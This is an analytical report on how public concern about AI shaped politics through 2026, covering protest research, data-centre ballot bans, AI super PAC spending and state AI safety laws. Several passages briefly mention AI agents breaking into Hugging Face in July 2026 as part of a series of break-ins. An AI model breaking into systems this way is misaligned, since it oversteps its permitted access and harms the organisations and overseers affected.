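*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants first read about a group that was randomly described as using either moderate or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the group either held peaceful demonstrations or took actions such as dousing meat trucks in blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group was 73 on a 100-point scale when the first group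 was radical and 69 when it wasn't. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Reading about one group straight after the other probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in ordinary life.

Some evidence from outside experiments points to the same effect. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed the same people before and after the blockade and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) connected the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But a United Nations climate summit that month may also have contributed.

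Moderates can also gain support by distancing themselves from radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found this effect for moderate climate activists. Disruption doesn't seem to damage the cause itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 689 people in Australia and Britain, in which extreme tactics put people off the activists but did not reduce their support for action on climate change.

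### What have campaigns against AI risk achieved?

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its protests have usually drawn dozens of people. In June 2025, about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse Google of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. Two months later, around 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI that made the same complaint. Few protests about AI risk have visibly reached politicians as this one did, but it didn't produce a rule, and it took place outside the United States and China.

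Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, demands a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. Starting in September 2025, co-founder Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and a few other activists fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI. The strikes got some press coverage, but neither company stopped.

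Open letters have attracted many more people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including leading AI researchers and prominent conservatives. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence makes a similar demand, but that doesn't show that the statement persuaded him. Signing a statement also takes much less effort than joining a local group, and Madestam and colleagues' research suggests that the local groups are what make a protest matter later.

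In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the speed of frontier AI development. Employees have more leverage than outsiders because AI companies compete for skilled staff and would struggle to replace hundreds of them. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. The letter may have influenced them, but so may the break-ins that began in the same month.

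Street protests seem to have stayed small even after the break-ins. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall in October, before a council hearing on AI safety. The council was already going to hold the hearing, so the protest probably did not cause it.

Some campaigners hope that demands for a complete ban will make milder rules look moderate. Simpson and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this, because a radical agenda had almost no effect on support for the moderate group. Radical tactics did increase that support, but they greatly reduced support for the radicals themselves, and few AI protesters have used them.

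### Why did opposition to data centres spread?

A data centre is easier to protest against than loss of control over AI because it has a physical site and its developer usually needs the local council to rezone the land or approve the plans. Residents can fight each of these decisions. In many American cities, they can also collect signatures to put a new rule to the voters or to remove the officials who approved the project.

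Opponents also have many reasons to object. According to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), residents blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and worried about noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by survey researchers, reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its makers and 10% the cost of utilities. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, but people are more likely to agree that a reason matters than to think of it themselves.

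Opposition also crosses party lines, even though President Trump supports data centres. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. Republicans who trust Trump on AI in general may still not want a noisy data centre nearby.

In November 2026, voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 American homes, and removed three city commissioners. In November 2025, the commission had approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta by an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). The ban came a year after that unpopular decision, whereas Congress took seventeen months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, though a city charter is much easier to change than federal law. The city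 doesn't know whether the ban affects Meta's project.

### How much have opponents stopped?

The best-known count of affected projects comes from Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs. Using news reports, legal filings and other public sources, it estimated that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. For the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed.

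These totals probably overstate what opponents achieved. They include the full value of a $10 billion project whether it is delayed by six months or abandoned, and some delayed projects may have had trouble with finance or power supply. 10a Labs sells advice about risks, so it has some interest in making this risk look large. But individual cases are easy to find. Blaze Media's *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard*, an opinion article, mentions residents near Indianapolis who blocked a rezoning that Google wanted.

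Many local governments have also adopted moratoria, which suspend new projects for a set period. Texas went further in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections to the power grid during an energy audit. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) notes that he had previously encouraged companies to build data centres in the state. Public anger may have influenced him, since he faced an election in November, but data centres had also strained the grid, which would have given him reason to act even if nobody had complained.

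In November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, counted 41, according to Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers*, while others counted as many as 47. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a consultancy's count of 44 restrictive measures passed, 21 of them in Ohio. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts communities rather than measures, and reports that all 18 that voted in Ohio chose to limit data centres. The table shows some of the results.

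| Place | What voters chose | Share in favour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | about 67 |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | 80 |
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban above 7.5 megawatts | 76 |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban on all data centres | 77 |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Refusal of four zoning changes | about 80 |
| Oxford County, Maine | 180-day moratorium | 76 |
| Morgan, Illinois | Advice to officials to impose restrictions | 88 |

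The measures varied greatly in strength. The one in Morgan only advised officials. In Kansas, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), a measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. More votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December.

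The one defeat was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explains that residents only rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects, though some reports called this a vote for data centres.

Slade and colleagues, who work for an advocacy group that opposes large technology companies, counted 265,967 votes on these measures, 77% of them for restrictions. That is a tiny part of the national electorate, and measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results don't mean that three-quarters of Americans want a ban. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found 57% support for legal restrictions across Ohio, well below the average of about 73% for the bans that passed there.

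The bans may also come too late for many projects. Ohio has more than 200 planned or under construction, and WVXU reports that those already permitted or under construction will probably go ahead. Refusing a project can also be expensive. The developer Thor Equities sued the city of Urbana in June after the city changed its zoning rules and imposed a moratorium. The company has offered to pay Urbana $50 million if the project goes ahead, while the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps fighting the lawsuit and loses. It seems unclear whether the new ban changes this.

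State-wide rules would matter more than local ones. Conserve Ohio, the coalition behind several of the local measures, is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment in 2027 to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Ohio's governor-elect has proposed a conditional moratorium. Goldman Sachs has told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of planned American capacity, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

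### How have the industry and its defenders replied?

The industry says that communities that reject data centres are turning away money. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's claim that data centres contributed $9.1 billion to the state's economy in 2025 and supported 69,600 jobs. The jobs figure includes construction workers, many of whom leave when the building is finished, so a town considering a data centre should ask how many permanent jobs it will get.

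Companies have also made some concessions. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, admitted that the industry needed to earn trust and be more open before starting construction. Another industry group announced a voluntary pledge to avoid straining local power and water supplies. OpenAI reportedly plans to call data centres "AI compute campuses", though the new name seems unlikely to win over people whose electricity bills have risen.

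Gardner and Huddleston (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, accept that communities may decide what to build locally but reject a national ban. They also mention that Google is expanding in Malaysia, which suggests that some of the building would move abroad under a ban. The distinction between local and national decisions is reasonable, but it works less well for electricity, because a data centre in one town can raise bills in the next.

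### Does blocking data centres make AI safer?

AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train frontier models, so expensive or scarce data centres could slow them down. Restrictions on building them would also affect companies that ignore open letters. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell about 9% the day after the election. Investors may have been worried about such restrictions, or they may have been reacting to Democrats winning control of Congress.

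Most opponents of data centres object to their local effects rather than to AI itself. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI in general. A company could address nearly all the common complaints by building in a remote desert, generating its own electricity, recycling its water and paying generous local taxes, and still train the same model with the same risks. The bans also don't distinguish between data centres that train frontier models and those that store family photographs.

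A company that loses in Piqua can also try another county, state or country, and American regulators may have less control over what it does abroad. A delay might be useful, but only if governments use the time to write safety rules. If many states imposed moratoria at once, building would slow down much more, but companies might then use more of their computing power for training and less for customers.

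Opposition to data centres may help AI safety by getting politicians' attention. It has made AI an election issue, and a politician who learns about AI companies through a fight over electricity may become interested in their other risks. But it could also reduce demand for rules on AI models themselves. On Wlezien's thermostatic model, voters who see politicians restricting data centres may feel that somebody has finally regulated AI.

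### Why does China have no comparable movement?

Data centres get little attention on the Chinese internet, according to ChinaTalk. One reason is that China is building far fewer AI data centres than the United States. Another is that residents have much less power to stop one. The state owns urban land and gives people only time-limited rights to use it. Villages own rural land collectively, and their leaders often make deals without residents' real consent. An American homeowner can refuse to sell or delay a project in court, while a Chinese one usually has to accept the collective decision. Environmental reviews are also weaker in China.

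Weak property rights can't be the whole explanation, since people in Chinese cities have marched against chemical plants despite having no more control over the land. Residents were afraid of those plants but seem uninterested in data centres. A student who did fieldwork in Guizhou, a province with many data centres, found that locals were mostly indifferent. Temporary workers build the centres, outsiders get the technical jobs, and many residents don't know anyone who works in the industry. The main benefit residents could think of was an annual technology exhibition, when schools close and families get a day out.

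Even people in China who did object would find it hard to organise a movement. They can't put a ban on the ballot or vote out the officials who approved a project, and censors are especially likely to delete posts that call on people to gather. The government also suppresses independent organisations, as it did when workers in Shenzhen tried to form their own union in 2018 and some were jailed. A village might still win a local dispute quietly, but it would struggle to join up with other villages the way Conserve Ohio joined up towns. Where AI has brought people close to open protest, as in Wuhan's robotaxi dispute, the issue has been their jobs.

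## Did concern about AI change the American elections of 2026?

AI was a prominent issue in the elections of November 2026, but there is little evidence that it decided who won. Democrats took control of Congress, and Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also furious about living costs and the war in Iran. Democrats who attacked AI companies or data centres often won, but so did many other Democrats.

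### Who paid to influence AI policy?

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would pre-empt state AI laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Other large donations came from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna.

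Public First, which wants stricter oversight of AI, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

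Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The table shows their records, as NDTV Profit reported them just after the election.

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 | 59% |

Two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner at that point, including the Senate race in Mississippi, so its total could rise to 43. Public First's spending figure comes from the group itself. According to an independent tracker run by the writer Molly White, all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on House and Senate races. The networks' own totals are probably higher partly because they also spent on state races. By either count, Elon Musk alone spent far more, at over $445 million.

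The large networks' advertisements mostly avoided AI, but two smaller groups made it a campaign issue. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 to counter the industry's groups. Curi reported that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states.

### Why do win rates say so little?

A super PAC can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose it supports 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in close races, and its advertisements don't change any votes. All 40 candidates in safe seats would win, as would about half of the others. That makes about 44 wins in 48 races, or 92%, which is better than Leading the Future's record.

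Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future also tended to back likely winners. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

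The industry's losses are also hard to interpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, including $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so the losses mainly involve crypto. Donors may also send money to candidates who are already in trouble, and who can lose even if the money wins them some votes.

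### What happened in the most closely watched races?

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He came second in the Democratic primary in June.

The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. It also doesn't show that the industry bought the seat, since the side that spent less won. NDTV Profit suggests that Leading the Future's advertisements contributed to Bores's defeat, but nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

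Leading the Future won, but lost support from donors as a result. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million, although he had already given the same amount that year. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Sledge thinks the race may have persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile.

In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, a Republican senator whom Trump had chosen for the race. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". But Andrews also promised phone-free schools and better protection for children online, so her campaign wasn't only about data centres.

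Reports of how much the industry spent on Graham vary because they count different committees. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* puts spending by American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, at over $2 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also counts Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC. NDTV Profit's figure is more than $4.1 million. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Building the Future stepped in during the final weeks, as the seat looked increasingly vulnerable, so its spending can't explain why Graham was in trouble in the first place. She finished with 46.5% of the vote, and might have done slightly worse without that money.

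Manny Rutinel is the clearest case of a candidate who campaigned on AI regulation and won. As a state legislator in Colorado, he sponsored what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill, and the bill was central to his campaign for Congress. Public First supported him. But Republicans had won his district, Colorado's 8th, by less than one percentage point in 2024, so most Democrats would probably have won it in a year as good for their party as 2026. His victory still suggests that a candidate with a record of regulating AI can win a marginal seat.

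### What did voters tell the exit polls?

In NBC's exit poll, about two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Asked how much data centres mattered to their votes for Congress, 23% called them "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

Reports differ on whether this question asked about "AI and data centers", "AI data centers" or just "data centers". The wording matters because someone angry about her electricity bill but with no opinion on AI could easily call data centers crucial, so the 56% is poor evidence of how many people voted with loss of control over AI in mind.

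CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, since the big American television networks have long pooled their exit polling.

In an NBC poll in October, by contrast, only 3% chose AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both results can be right, because a voter can call six issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll also ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

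An issue that voters call crucial may not have changed their votes. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centres can truthfully say that they mattered to her, even though she would have voted Democratic anyway. CBS found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

### Did AI decide any races?

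Democrats advertised heavily on data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on advertisements mentioning AI data centres, in 137 races. Democrats accounted for $234 million of this. Citing a survey that Hart Research conducted after the election, the clean energy advocacy group Climate Power says Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground districts by election day, after having none in August.

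The survey suggests that the advertisements worked, but Climate Power selected and described the results itself. Voters who were turning against Republicans over prices may have started to prefer Democrats on many other issues, including data centres.

However, Reason cites a post on X which found that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centres, so that Democrats couldn't use the issue to stand out. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult districts may have been more likely to choose the subject, and would have done worse than other Democrats whatever they advertised.

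Candidates for whom party and AI backing should have had opposite effects are more informative. If AI had been decisive, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. But most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune count cited by Stan. The Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept his seat in a hard-fought Florida district, although Leading the Future had supported him in the primaries. Party seems to have mattered much more than which side of the AI debate a candidate's donors were on.

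Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, the Democrat who beat him. Because both were Democrats, a national swing between the parties can't explain the result, so this may be the race that AI money is most likely to have influenced. But Gonzalez-Torres may have had other advantages, and we don't know how many votes the advertisements changed.

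Abdul El-Sayed's victory in Michigan's Senate race is a further sign that strong positions on AI don't necessarily put voters off. He called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted to ban superintelligence. But he also raised and spent much more than his Republican opponent.

Public concern may have affected candidates' promises more than the results. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, who was running for the Senate, both turned against data centres as opposition grew, but both lost. An issue can matter a great deal to voters without helping either party if candidates from both adopt the popular position.

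Nobody appears to have published a careful study of AI's effect on the results yet. Such a study could compare districts that had a data-centre dispute with districts that didn't but had similar past votes, candidates and campaign spending. A larger swing to the Democrats in the districts with disputes would be much better evidence of an effect than any win rate.

### What do the networks think happened?

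Carson called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He expects AI safety to be a test for politicians of both parties in 2028. But seven of Public First's 17 candidates were not elected, and the industry's candidates suffered from the same national swing as other Republicans.

Leading the Future also claimed success. It says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and told its supporters to build a broad coalition. But Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

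Guardrails Alliance thinks the revolt against data centres showed that siding with technology companies is dangerous for politicians. Bores agrees and has called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite" for a campaign.

### How can money change policy without changing votes?

Campaign money can deter legislators from taking up an issue. Suppose a congresswoman is considering an AI safety bill. She has seen Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it would do the same to her. Her voters like the idea of the bill, but few would choose a candidate because of it, so she decides to work on housing instead. Leading the Future has spent nothing in her district, and her voters never find out that she considered the bill.

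This makes deterrence cheap, since one expensive attack can frighten hundreds of legislators. Sledge describes Fairshake as the model. It built a huge fund, punished candidates who opposed its preferred rules and gave money to allies in both parties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says Leading the Future similarly tried to intimidate lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone.

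The threat works only if legislators believe the industry would attack them and the attack would hurt. The industry's losses in November weakened that belief, after Bores's defeat had strengthened it. White thinks crypto super PACs have lost much of their power over Congress for this reason. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters who want AI safeguards more than they fear the industry's money. Legislators who oppose the industry can also now hope for help from Public First, though its $15 million did not prevent Bores's defeat.

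Deterrence works better for stopping a law than for passing one, because opponents of a federal bill need to stop it at only one of several stages. That helps Leading the Future block strict federal rules. But the group also wants Congress to pre-empt state laws, and for that it needs legislators to vote for a bill, so scaring them into doing nothing isn't enough.

The network may donate to safe candidates to win their goodwill, which would explain why it spent money on races it couldn't affect. The results have been mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, emphasises the need to protect American innovation. But Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

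Deterrence is hard to measure because it leaves little evidence. Researchers could check whether legislators who feared a primary challenge sponsored fewer AI bills after Bores lost in June. But AI agents broke into Hugging Face only weeks later, which gave those legislators a new reason to sponsor more bills and could hide any deterrent effect.

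## Has American AI policy followed public opinion?

American AI policy has moved towards what most voters say they want, but mainly in a few states, and usually after leading AI companies have accepted the rules. By early December 2026, almost five months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI safety law. Whether that is unusual depends on how often American majorities get what they want on other issues.

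### How often do majorities get their way?

Page and Shapiro found in 1983 that policy often moved in the same direction as opinion. In 2014 Page and another political scientist, Martin Gilens, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They compared the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th income percentile and the positions of interest groups. Each predicted policy on its own. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the affluent had a weight of 0.76, interest groups 0.56 and middle-income people only 0.03.

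But affluent and middle-income Americans agree about most policies, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which he gave average citizens a true weight of about 0.4, and in more than a fifth of trials the method still estimated it at roughly zero. He also found that when the two groups disagreed in the real data, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent.

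Gilens had also tried looking only at policies on which income groups clearly disagreed. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) showed that this restriction can hide the influence of the poor.

| Support among the poor | Chance of passing if the rich are keener | Chance of passing if the poor are keener |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | – |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
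| 70% | – | 30% |

In each column, 20 points more support among the poor raises a policy's chance of passing by 10 points. But if the two columns contain the same number of policies, the average chance is 30% in every row, so politicians appear to ignore the poor completely. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears when the groups are combined.

Enns thinks Gilens's data can't show which income group politicians listen to, so he looked at the public as a whole. Public opinion and business groups both predicted policy change, and the difference between them was too small to rule out chance. He doesn't claim to have proved what caused the changes.

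Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ended up about where the middle class would want it. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people can benefit from a policy without having caused it. The same could be true of AI policy. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now want slower development too, so voters might get a law they want mainly because the companies came to support it.

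Americans often don't get the policy changes they want, even when large majorities agree. Bashir reports that when at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted a change, it happened only 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the affluent. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but this record gives them little reason to expect it quickly.

### Why isn't a large majority enough?

A politician has more to fear from a small group that will vote based on an issue than from a large group that won't. Suppose 70% of voters in a district want mandatory safety audits and 30% don't. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over audits, their congressman would lose 0.7% of the electorate by voting against audits and 3% by voting for them.

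Opponents of AI rules are also better organised than supporters. If a bill would make a company pay for audits, the company can hire people to read every clause and propose changes, while most voters never hear of the bill.

*Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, a study of seven prominent questions about health and immigration, found that even on such issues states were more likely to follow public opinion when the majority was large. Matsusaka's *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy* compared policy with opinion on ten issues in all 50 states. It found that states chose what the majority wanted 59% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, but did so considerably more often where citizens could put laws on the ballot. The data-centre bans in Ohio fit this pattern.

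### How did California get from a veto to a law?

The table lists the main decisions on AI safety, state AI laws and data centres since 2024.

| Date | Decision | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 29 Sep 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | None |
| 1 Jul 2025 | Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws | State laws stay in force |
| 29 Sep 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Binding |
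| 11 Dec 2025 | President orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | None directly |
| Dec 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 |
| Jul 2026 | Illinois adopts SB 315 | Binding |
| 29 Sep 2026 | Six company heads sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 4 Oct 2026 | President announces an AI task force | None yet |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Senate votes 73 to 25 to advance a bill on data centres and energy | None yet |

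SB 1047, a bill by then state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were.

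It is hard to say whether Newsom defied public opinion. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that about 70% of Californians supported the bill, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28%. The two polls described the bill differently, and respondents who hadn't heard of it had little else to go on. Many people wanted AI regulated, but Newsom could reasonably doubt that most voters wanted this particular bill.

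After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. That September he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

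Pew found almost the same level of national concern about AI in 2025 as in 2024, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025. The second bill was milder, the experts had given him a basis for it, and the industry fought it less hard. Public concern may still explain why he wanted to sign an AI safety law at all.

### Did voters defeat the moratorium on state laws?

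In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known about that clause and would have voted no if she had. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

Polls suggested that the moratorium was unpopular, but its most visible opponents were people who stood to lose from it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to Congress taking away their states' powers. Child-safety groups and musicians also opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a compromise, then led the effort to remove the clause. She argued that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting people until it had passed protections of its own.

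The Senate was less united than the margin suggests, because even supporters of the moratorium such as Ted Cruz voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Public opinion probably made removing it easier, since no senator had to worry that voters would punish them, but organised groups and state officials seem to have been mainly responsible for its defeat.

The White House tried again without Congress on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still has to persuade a court or Congress to do so.

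The order also called for a federal law to override state AI laws, except those on child safety and data centres. Voters in both parties worry about these subjects, so the exceptions may have been a concession to public opinion, though they may equally have been one to Republican governors.

Technology companies say they can't comply with 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

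### Did other states follow their voters?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, shortly after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. New York's voters got a law, but the industry had a good deal of influence over the final version, which OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke of favourably.

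Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in is unlikely to have prompted the measure, because the state's legislature normally finishes its regular session by the end of May.

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were backing two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both date from 2025, so they can't have started as a response to the break-ins either. As first written, SB 813 proposed having independent organisations certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Most Americans like the idea of independent checks, but companies have their own reasons to support them. They might prefer a private certifier to a state agency, or hope that certification will help them in court.

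States sometimes pass AI laws that the industry opposes. In 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, a broad AI bill, despite opposition from CCIA, a tech trade group. CCIA then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it.

### Why did states move before Congress?

State legislatures introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, by CCIA's count. A proposal that fails in one of the 50 legislatures can still succeed in another, while a federal proposal can only go through Congress.

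Laws also pass more easily in a state that one party controls. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states acted. In Congress, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Republicans led both houses in 2025 and 2026, and according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), they mostly focused on supporting innovation rather than setting safeguards.

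Large states can also regulate companies well beyond their borders. A developer won't build one model for California and another for Nevada, so a California safety rule protects people in Nevada too. Congress may therefore have felt less need to act, but companies also have a reason to want a federal law that replaces the state ones.

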